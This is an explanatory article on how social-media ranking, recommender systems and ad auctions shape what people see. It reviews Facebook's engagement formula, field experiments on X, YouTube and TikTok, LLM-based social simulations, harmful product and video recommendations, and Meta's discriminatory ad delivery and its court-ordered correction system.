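Setting the value to zero seems to have worked. According to Nieman Lab, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their level of activity did not change. Facebook did not have to give up engagement for better content in this case, but the wider change to downstream MSI might still have reduced engagement.

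The repair did nothing about hostile comments. In the worked example, removing the points for 30 angry reactions cuts the quarrel's total from 1,390 to 1,240. After the discount for strangers, the quarrel scores 372, still more than the family photo's 350. A post with hundreds of angry reactions and few comments would have fallen much further.

Facebook also pushed down harmful posts by cutting their scores after ranking. If the system classified a post as harmful, it could halve the score, which was usually enough to move the post far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving those still left them at the top. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working". As with the components of a retry storm, the penalty worked well under ordinary conditions but failed when another part of the system produced extreme scores.

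Facebook disputed that MSI had been a reckless experiment. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. She added that the company kept refining the formula in response to research and feedback. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems.

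In August 2021, about 16 months after Stepanov's meeting with Zuckerberg, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

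## What experiments show about feed ranking and its users

Facebook's documents show that its ranking rewarded posts that made people angry, but they reveal much less about how those posts affected readers. Researchers outside the companies have studied the effects of ranking on users mostly on Twitter (now X) and YouTube, by comparing feeds that order posts differently. The evidence is strongest for effects on what people see, weaker for effects on how they feel, and weakest for effects on what they believe.

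Much of this research measures affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. A feed could change this hostility without changing how much people disagree about policy, or the reverse.

### What Twitter's ranking added to the feed

A feed may be full of angry posts simply because its user follows angry people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of the same person's feed to separate the ranking's effect from the user's choices. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

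The differences in the table are in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. All the differences were statistically significant.

| What users rated | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
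| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

The ranking therefore had a fairly large effect on how angry the political tweets it showed were, and a small effect on how readers felt about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' emotions and hostility. Its ratings showed a similar pattern, so the results don't depend only on how users read the tweets.

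The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. They gave their reactions just after reading each tweet, and those reactions may not last.

The comparison could also understate the ranking's influence. Users may have followed some accounts because the ranking had shown them those accounts, and people who tweet may have learned to write the kind of tweet it promoted. Both effects would make the tweets in the newest-first feed angrier too, and so shrink the measured difference.

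### Ranking by what users say they want

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, but users in this study said they wanted fewer political tweets like the ones it selected. Engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted, as it was with clickbait on Facebook.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by those answers instead. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. Each user's new feed contained the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets collected for them. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed.

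But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. A feed like this might be more pleasant to read but show people less of what their opponents think.

This part of the study was exploratory and had very few tweets to choose from. About half of them came from the engagement ranking, so there may not have been many polite tweets from the other side. In another variant, Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between tweets with the same score. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more tweets from their own side, which suggests that a platform could combine users' preferences with another goal.

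### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a hostile feed changes people's feelings over time, which a reaction to a single tweet doesn't establish. For a week, they changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study.

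Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with a control group whose feed kept its original order. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

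The day after each experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer in the group that saw fewer hostile posts than in its control group, and 2.5 degrees colder in the group that saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States, but the equivalent is that long mainly because the national average moves slowly. The margins of error are also wide, and the true effect of reducing hostile posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. The results are more convincing together, because the two experiments changed exposure in opposite directions and feelings moved accordingly.

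Short surveys inside the feed also showed an effect on emotions. Users who saw fewer hostile posts reported anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported anger about five points higher. These differences did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived.

Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. Zuckerberg was reportedly willing to change Facebook's formula only if the change did not reduce engagement much, and this result suggests that hiding hostile posts may reduce it only slightly. But a one-week study of people who used X on a computer could have missed a modest drop, which might still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

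Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that Twitter's ranking favoured hostility. The reason may be that the researchers compared posts that X's ranking had already selected, and a moderate post may have had to be unusually engaging in some other way to reach the feed.

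### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues showed that ranking changes they designed can affect people's feelings. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking that X actually used. In summer 2023, when X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

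Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. For each effect, they compared people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

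| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. A combined index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on, and 0.02 when they switched it off. The group that started with the algorithm was about three times as large as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching it off had so little effect.

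Partisanship, affective polarisation and well-being stayed about the same in both groups. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithmic feed on had a different effect from switching it off because of the accounts that people began to follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and less than half as many from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

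People who switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from the accounts they follow. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. If they had gone back to that setting, they would have kept seeing those posts. For people who had used the algorithm for years, most of its influence may likewise have remained after they switched it off.

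This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment did not test it directly. A direct test would require switching the algorithm on for some people and later switching it off for a random half of them. The two starting groups also differed, because people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

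*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, recruited before the 2024 election. The researchers used paid quizzes to get some of them to follow particular video creators. Following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy attitudes to the left. This shows that the accounts people follow can influence their opinions, but not how often a ranking leads people to follow those accounts.

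### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect

In the best-known earlier test, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

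The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no significant effect on political attitudes on X either. Both studies also found no effect on affective polarisation. The X study's main new result came from people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, a group the Meta experiment did not include.

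The platforms may also have different effects. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, and a ranking that promoted both sides equally might not move average opinion. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their results apply to one platform at one time, and that its owner's preferences could matter.

Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on affective polarisation, but they made a much more concentrated change, removing nearly all of the most hostile posts, and surveyed people a day later. Switching between X's two feeds changes the mix of posts in many ways at once, so it could easily have a smaller effect on how people feel about the other party.

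Studies that paid people to leave Facebook offer some further support, because leaving also removes posts from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues report that leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 study. In a 2020 study, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook also gain free time and lose contact with friends there, so these studies can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

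These experiments can't show how publishers and political parties would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, and neither could the tests that Facebook ran before launching its 2018 formula. A Polish party reportedly posted negative messages to suit that formula, and those messages would have reached people with chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the Meta study. Its results are good evidence that removing the algorithm for a few months does little to change one person's attitudes, but they can't rule out a larger effect on politics through what people publish.

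### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched and might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Liu, Hu and colleagues distinguish this "rabbit hole" from a "filter bubble", in which a system recommends more of what a viewer already agrees with but nothing more extreme (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

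Early audits gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues that covered 349 channels and nearly six million commenters. People who commented on moderately right-wing "alternative" channels often went on to comment on far-right ones. YouTube recommended far-right channels alongside the alternative ones, but the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream media to the far right. The commenting pattern could reflect the recommendations or the viewers' own interests. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and politically neutral content, the opposite of what Tufekci had concluded.

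*Systematic review*, a review of research on YouTube and problematic content, points out that most of these studies looked at recommendations that YouTube had not personalised. Tufekci's claim was about personalised recommendations, so such studies could miss the effect she described. Later researchers studied real viewers or used automated accounts trained to imitate them.

Chen and colleagues tracked a national sample of Americans through their browsers for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022). According to Liu and colleagues, few of them watched extremist videos, and those who did tended to subscribe to the channels that posted them and were more likely to hold hostile sexist attitudes. This suggests that many viewers were seeking out such videos, although a recommendation could have introduced them to a channel before they subscribed.

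In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts to have particular political leanings and found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. Recommendations became more extreme as an account followed them, but Liu and colleagues note that the increase was small. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users, then switched them from extreme to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system traps people.

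### Testing slanted recommendations on real viewers

These audits measured what YouTube recommended, but not whether the recommendations changed anyone's mind. Liu and colleagues tested that in four experiments between 2021 and 2024, recruiting 8,883 Americans. They built a website that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next one from four recommendations. They could watch up to five videos in all. For some, two of the four recommendations agreed with the previous video and two opposed it. For others, three agreed with it and one opposed it, as in a filter bubble. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes.

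The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of like-minded videos they chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. But the recommendations had almost no effect on attitudes. There were only two significant changes in policy opinions, both in the third experiment. The larger was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to one person in five moving up one step on every five-point question. Trust in the media and affective polarisation hardly changed either.

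The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole effect by showing participants a fixed series of minimum-wage videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed about equally extreme. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Among moderates, however, it did matter whether the videos were liberal or conservative. The study could therefore detect persuasion, which makes the lack of a detectable effect from extremity more informative.

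These findings are good reasons to doubt that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about people who watch for years, or about a small group that is unusually easy to influence. For ethical reasons, the experiments also avoided subjects such as white nationalism, which were central to the original worry. YouTube changed its system in 2019, so Tufekci may have been right about the version she saw.

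### Political slant in recommendations

A system can also favour some political views without leading anyone towards extremes. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied YouTube's French news section before the 2022 presidential election. They used automated accounts with no viewing history, so past viewing could not affect the recommendations. Over 12,000 sessions, politicians from the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, while newspapers and radio stations rarely appeared. Figeac and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the ranking. But those politicians may also have posted more videos or had keener audiences, and a count of recommendations alone can't separate these causes.

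Audits in the United States have reached different conclusions about the direction of any political slant. A 2022 study of real users by Brown and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that recommendations leaned slightly right of centre for everyone. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 automated accounts, found that they leaned left. The studies used different accounts and methods, so neither is conclusive.

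In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report 323 tests with automated accounts. They trained most of the accounts on either Democratic or Republican videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts saw about 11.5% more videos favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of those videos attacked Democrats.

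Ibrahim and colleagues found that likes, comments and other visible measures of popularity did not explain the difference. They could not determine whether it came from TikTok's ranking, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations. The viewers were automated accounts, so the study could not measure whether the videos changed people's opinions.

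### Would users divide themselves anyway?

Some researchers doubt that ranking is the main problem. They think people follow and repost those they agree with, which alone is enough to divide a network into hostile camps. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tried to show this by simulating a platform with 500 users. A language model generated each user's posts and selected what to repost and whom to follow, using a personality based on data from a US election survey.

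The simulated users divided sharply by party. On an index from −1 (every link is within a group) to 1 (every link is between groups), the average was −0.84. By the index's usual definition, this means about 92% of links were between members of the same group. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was very weak (0.11).

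Larooij and Törnberg concluded that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic model included a simple one. The model showed each user five posts from followed accounts and five widely reposted ones from strangers. A better test of their claim is the version that showed the strangers' posts in chronological order. The partisan division did not shrink in that version, which supports their argument. But the most-followed user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56, so the ranking had caused much of the inequality in attention. Strangely, the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

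Larooij and Törnberg tested five other remedies, including hiding follower counts and showing more posts from the other party. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced division the most, but it moved the index only to −0.74, which means about 87% of links were within the same group. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The weight this result deserves depends on whether the simulated users behave like people. Larooij and Törnberg themselves warned in an earlier review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), that language models often exaggerate the traits of social groups. If the model overstates how strongly Democrats prefer Democrats, a divided network is almost inevitable. They also explained that such a simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that it did so in the real world.

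Small design choices can also change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Writing the same personality description as a list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points in one model and about 1 point in another. In their simulation of a social network, showing each user ten posts instead of five made the network slightly more divided, while changing how much the users remembered had no significant effect. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from three language models, which is somewhat reassuring, but they ran each version of the platform only five times.

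Simulations can provide better evidence when researchers check them against people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. The results for one of them, adding news to the feed, broadly matched those of a comparable study with human participants. Moving news higher in the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, but the researchers did not compare that result with a human study.

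The studies of real users suggest that following and ranking are connected causes. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking added hostility beyond what came from the accounts people followed, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking changed which accounts people followed. A divided network is therefore partly a product of past rankings, and it could remain divided for some time after a platform adopted a better ranking.

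## How accurate predictions can add up to harmful recommendations and biased ad delivery

Recommender systems can also do harm without changing anyone's opinions. A system may correctly predict what each person will watch or buy, yet the predictions together may produce a result that almost everyone would reject. Online shops are the simplest example because their basic method needs little more than counting.

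### Counting shared buyers

In item-to-item recommendation, a shop works out which products tend to have the same buyers, then shows customers the products most similar, in this sense, to those they have bought. Amazon developed a well-known version. According to the IEEE Computer Society, it needs up to a thousand times less data space and works for hundreds of millions of users and tens of millions of items.

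*More on the Method Used by Amazon* explains the formula. Each product has a list of numbers with one entry per customer, which can be the customer's rating or simply 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. The similarity of two products is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors:

similarity(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|).

If the lists contain only ones and zeros, A · B is the number of customers who bought both products, and |A| is the square root of the number who bought A. The formula becomes

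similarity(A, B) = (buyers of both) / √(buyers of A × buyers of B),

which is 1 if the two products have exactly the same buyers and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose 100 customers have bought a particular tent.

| Product | Buyers | Also bought the tent | Similarity to the tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping stove | 64 | 40 | 40/√(100 × 64) = 0.50 |
| Sleeping mat | 225 | 45 | 45/√(100 × 225) = 0.30 |
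| Batteries | 2,500 | 50 | 50/√(100 × 2,500) = 0.10 |

More tent buyers bought batteries than a stove. But many people buy batteries, and the formula's denominator corrects for that, so the shop recommends the stove first.

The calculation doesn't use the words "tent" and "stove", so the shop would get the same results if it replaced every product's name with a random number. The formula doesn't represent what a product does, what happens when somebody combines it with another, or why anyone wanted it.

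The formula can also give a small group a lot of influence. If two obscure products have 12 buyers each and nine people bought both, their similarity is 9/12 = 0.75, which is higher than the similarity between the tent and the stove. Unless the shop requires a minimum number of buyers, those nine people's purchases determine what everyone else sees beside either product.

### Dangerous combinations of products

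In September 2017, Britain's Channel 4 News found that Amazon was suggesting combinations of products that could make a bomb. According to Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017), the suggestions appeared under "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who bought this item also bought". The broadcast came days after an apparently home-made bomb injured 30 people on a London Underground train.

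The products were legal to buy, and the suggestions don't show that anyone had bought them for an attack. People can buy the same combination for a lawful purpose, and the purchase records would look the same. The label "Frequently bought together" may have been accurate. Such a list is still dangerous because it gives a person with bad intentions a combination they would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

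Avoiding dangerous combinations is one of Rushby's unanticipated requirements, and counting purchases more accurately could not satisfy it. Somebody has to add information about what the products are, for instance as a list of pairs that the shop must never suggest. In its statement, Amazon said it was reviewing its website to make sure it presented the products "in an appropriate manner", but did not say what it would change.

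### Innocent videos in a harmful collection

In 2019, researchers found that YouTube was recommending families' innocent videos of children to viewers who appeared to have a sexual interest in children. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the *NZ Herald*, describes a ten-year-old girl near Rio de Janeiro who uploaded a video of herself and a friend playing. YouTube began suggesting it to people who were watching similar videos of other children, and it had thousands of views within days and soon had 400,000.

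The researchers, Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, came across the problem by chance while mapping Brazilian YouTube. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) describe in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* how they began with 1,851 channels and followed YouTube's channel recommendations for five rounds to build a network of 12,341 channels. They looked closely at about 3,000 of these, and about 50 led them to the videos of children. The researchers also had a server open videos and follow YouTube's top suggestions thousands of times. Some runs that started from sexual content led to a long series of videos of children.

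YouTube doesn't disclose how its system chooses videos, and the system is more complex than a table of shared viewers, but it also learns from what people watch. A grandparent and a viewer with a sexual interest in children can leave the same record when they watch a home movie. If enough viewers of the second kind watch the same home movies, it becomes accurate to predict that the next such viewer will watch them too, and each new view strengthens the pattern in the data.

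Most of the videos were harmless on their own, and the harm came from grouping them and showing them to this audience. Some videos linked to the children's social-media accounts, which made it easier for strangers to contact the children. Psychologists also told the *Times* that showing children's videos alongside sexual content, with high view counts displayed, could make a sexual interest in children seem normal.

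YouTube denied that its recommendations pushed viewers towards more extreme material (the "rabbit hole" effect), but even a system that only matched people with their existing interests would have collected these videos for this audience.

The automated runs show that certain routes existed but don't measure how many people followed them. On the researchers' map, more than half of the channels had a route to the problematic group, but most were over ten steps away, so an ordinary viewer was unlikely to get there by accident. The view counts are better evidence of a real audience. On some of the channels that seemed to belong to a parent or child, most of the videos the researchers checked had three or four views, while one had more than 250,000. Recommendations may not account for all of those views, because people also used comments to direct each other to such videos.

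### What YouTube changed

News outlets had reported the misuse of comments in February 2019, and YouTube responded by disabling comments on many videos of children. It kept recommending the videos, and months later it promoted the Brazilian girl's video. By then, the company knew that some viewers had a sexual interest in ordinary videos of children, so it could have foreseen that a system trained on what people watched would recommend such videos to those viewers.

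When the *Times* contacted YouTube, the company removed several videos but left many others up. The system stopped linking some of the videos to each other, which YouTube said was probably the result of routine adjustments. In June, YouTube announced in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that it had limited recommendations of videos showing "minors in risky situations" and had applied this change to tens of millions of videos. It had also barred younger children from live-streaming unless an adult was clearly with them.

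The researchers had proposed the simpler remedy of turning off recommendations for all videos of children, which YouTube could already identify automatically. YouTube refused because recommendations bring in most of its traffic, which creators depend on. Its narrower remedy relies on software to identify which videos put a child at risk, which is difficult when the video itself is innocent and the risk comes from who is watching.

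Outsiders had trouble checking whether the changes worked. While the *Times* was asking for comment, YouTube removed the channel recommendations that Kaiser and Rauchfleisch had relied on, saying that people seldom used them. The researchers therefore could not repeat their study. In December 2019, Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* reported YouTube's figure for the drop in US watch time on "borderline" videos recommended from channels that viewers did not subscribe to. That figure covers borderline content and harmful misinformation in general, so it doesn't show what happened to the videos of children.

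### How an auction can discriminate without instructions

Advertising systems also predict what people will do, but they combine the predictions with prices. Each time Facebook has space for an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

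total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The ad with the highest total value wins.

An employer can lose auctions to show its job ad to women even if women are more likely than men to click on it. Suppose the employer bids $2 per click and quality scores play no part. Facebook predicts a 1.2% chance that a woman will click and a 1% chance that a man will, so the ad is worth 2.4 cents in an auction for a woman and 2 cents in one for a man. A shop's ad is worth 3 cents for a woman and 1 cent for a man. Whenever the two ads compete, only men see the job ad, although the employer didn't ask for this and the shop only wanted to reach its customers.

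*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports this pattern in a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that was explicitly intended to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw the ad. Women clicked on it at higher rates than men, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. Younger women (aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute) cost more to reach because other advertisers particularly wanted them. A system that sought the cheapest audience therefore showed the ad mostly to men.

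In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same Facebook ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all adult US users. A small employer could therefore reach proportionally fewer women than a large one because it had less to spend.

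An ad auction can combine advertisers' choices into an unfair result even if each advertiser's choices are fair on their own. Ali and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work had shown that classifiers that are fair individually can be unfair as parts of a larger system.

### What Facebook's predictions added

Ali and colleagues found much larger differences when they kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. They ran one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics, both open to adults of any gender. The people who saw the bodybuilding ad were over 75% men, and those who saw the cosmetics ad were over 90% women.

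The picture caused most of this difference. With a blank picture and no text, the two ads still reached somewhat different audiences (48% and 40% men) because they linked to different websites. Adding text or a headline changed the gap little, but adding the pictures restored it in full. The researchers also swapped the pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed, with no significant change in how often each group clicked.

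This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures automatically, without relying on who clicked. To check, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but the file still contained the image data. Among all US users, pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached audiences of about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female ones, whether or not people could see the pictures. Viewers could not have caused the difference for the transparent pictures, which all looked identical to them.

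Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers used location instead. They took North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, and built an audience of white voters from one group of areas and Black voters from another. They could then infer viewers' race from Facebook's reports of where it had shown an ad. About 10% of deliveries fell outside those areas, so the researchers could not classify them.

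They then advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. All the ads ran at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy.

| Job advertised | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Janitor | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Supermarket cashier | up to 85% women |
| Taxi driver | up to 75% Black |

Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the ads faced the same competition. The audiences for housing ads also ranged from 51% to over 72% Black. A comparison ad that linked to Google had an audience close to the top of that range, so the unusual ads were those shown to a smaller share of Black users.

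The researchers spent only about $8,500 and tested their own ads, so they could not say how skewed the delivery of job and housing ads is in general. They also had Facebook optimize for clicks, and another goal might have produced different audiences. But the experiments were well controlled and are strong evidence that delivery can be skewed even when the targeting is neutral.

They don't establish how accurate Facebook's predictions were, but accurate predictions could have the same effect. A small difference in predicted interest can become a large difference in who sees an ad, because only one ad wins each auction. Suppose the best competing ad is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, and a job ad is worth 1.6 cents for men and 1.4 cents for women. Only men will see the job ad. In practice, competing ads vary between auctions, so the split is rarely so complete, but women who would have clicked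 still lose the chance to apply.

### The 2022 settlement

The earliest remedies addressed how advertisers targeted their ads. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postal code. This could not have prevented the skew that Ali and colleagues measured, because their ads did not target anyone by race or gender.

In 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice that covered delivery itself. It required Meta to build what the company calls the Variance Reduction System for housing ads. As Imana and colleagues describe it, the system compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the ad impressions, or showings, that users in the target audience received from any advertiser over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share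 of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

where the sum covers the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5 but the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to remove the difference.

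The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, for example, 91.7% must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by race. Meta uses the gender that users report, and estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

While an ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the ad's variance and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid for particular users. A machine-learning model determines the direction using a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but it isn't given the user's race or gender. Advertisers don't see these adjustments or what they cost.

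### What an independent audit found

Meta pays a reviewer, approved by the Justice Department, to check compliance using summary data from Meta. The reviewer doesn't run its own ads, but Imana and colleagues did, in what they describe as the first fully independent test of the system. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they advertised things like golf, a hair product and university courses instead. They tested six ads by race and by gender, on three audiences each, for a total of 36 pairs.

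The system reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of its 18 tests even without the system, so there was less to correct.

Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, however, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that the system had corrected. Those ratios would naturally be close to their own average. The test is therefore convincing evidence that the system makes different ads reach similar audiences, but weaker evidence about whether those audiences have the right proportions.

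With the correction on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Philosophers and computer scientists call a similar result "levelling down", where a system achieves equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The settlement allows this because it doesn't prohibit reducing the total audience.

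The settlement's formula also counts impressions instead of people. An algorithm could show a job ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the formula would treat the two groups as equal. The settlement's targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with almost 33,000 political ads from 2024. If a company left the largest 19% of those ads uncorrected, as the 81% target for race would permit, 78.9% of all impressions would go uncorrected. They did not find that Meta does this, but the reviewer's checks are not designed to detect it.

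Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seems to do much less. With no label, between 60% and 65% of the hair-product ad's audience was Black. Labelling it as a housing ad reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced it only to 55–60%. This comparison used a single ad on three audiences, so it is only suggestive. The settlement does not require Meta to meet the housing targets for these ads, and Imana and colleagues recommend that it publish the targets it does use.

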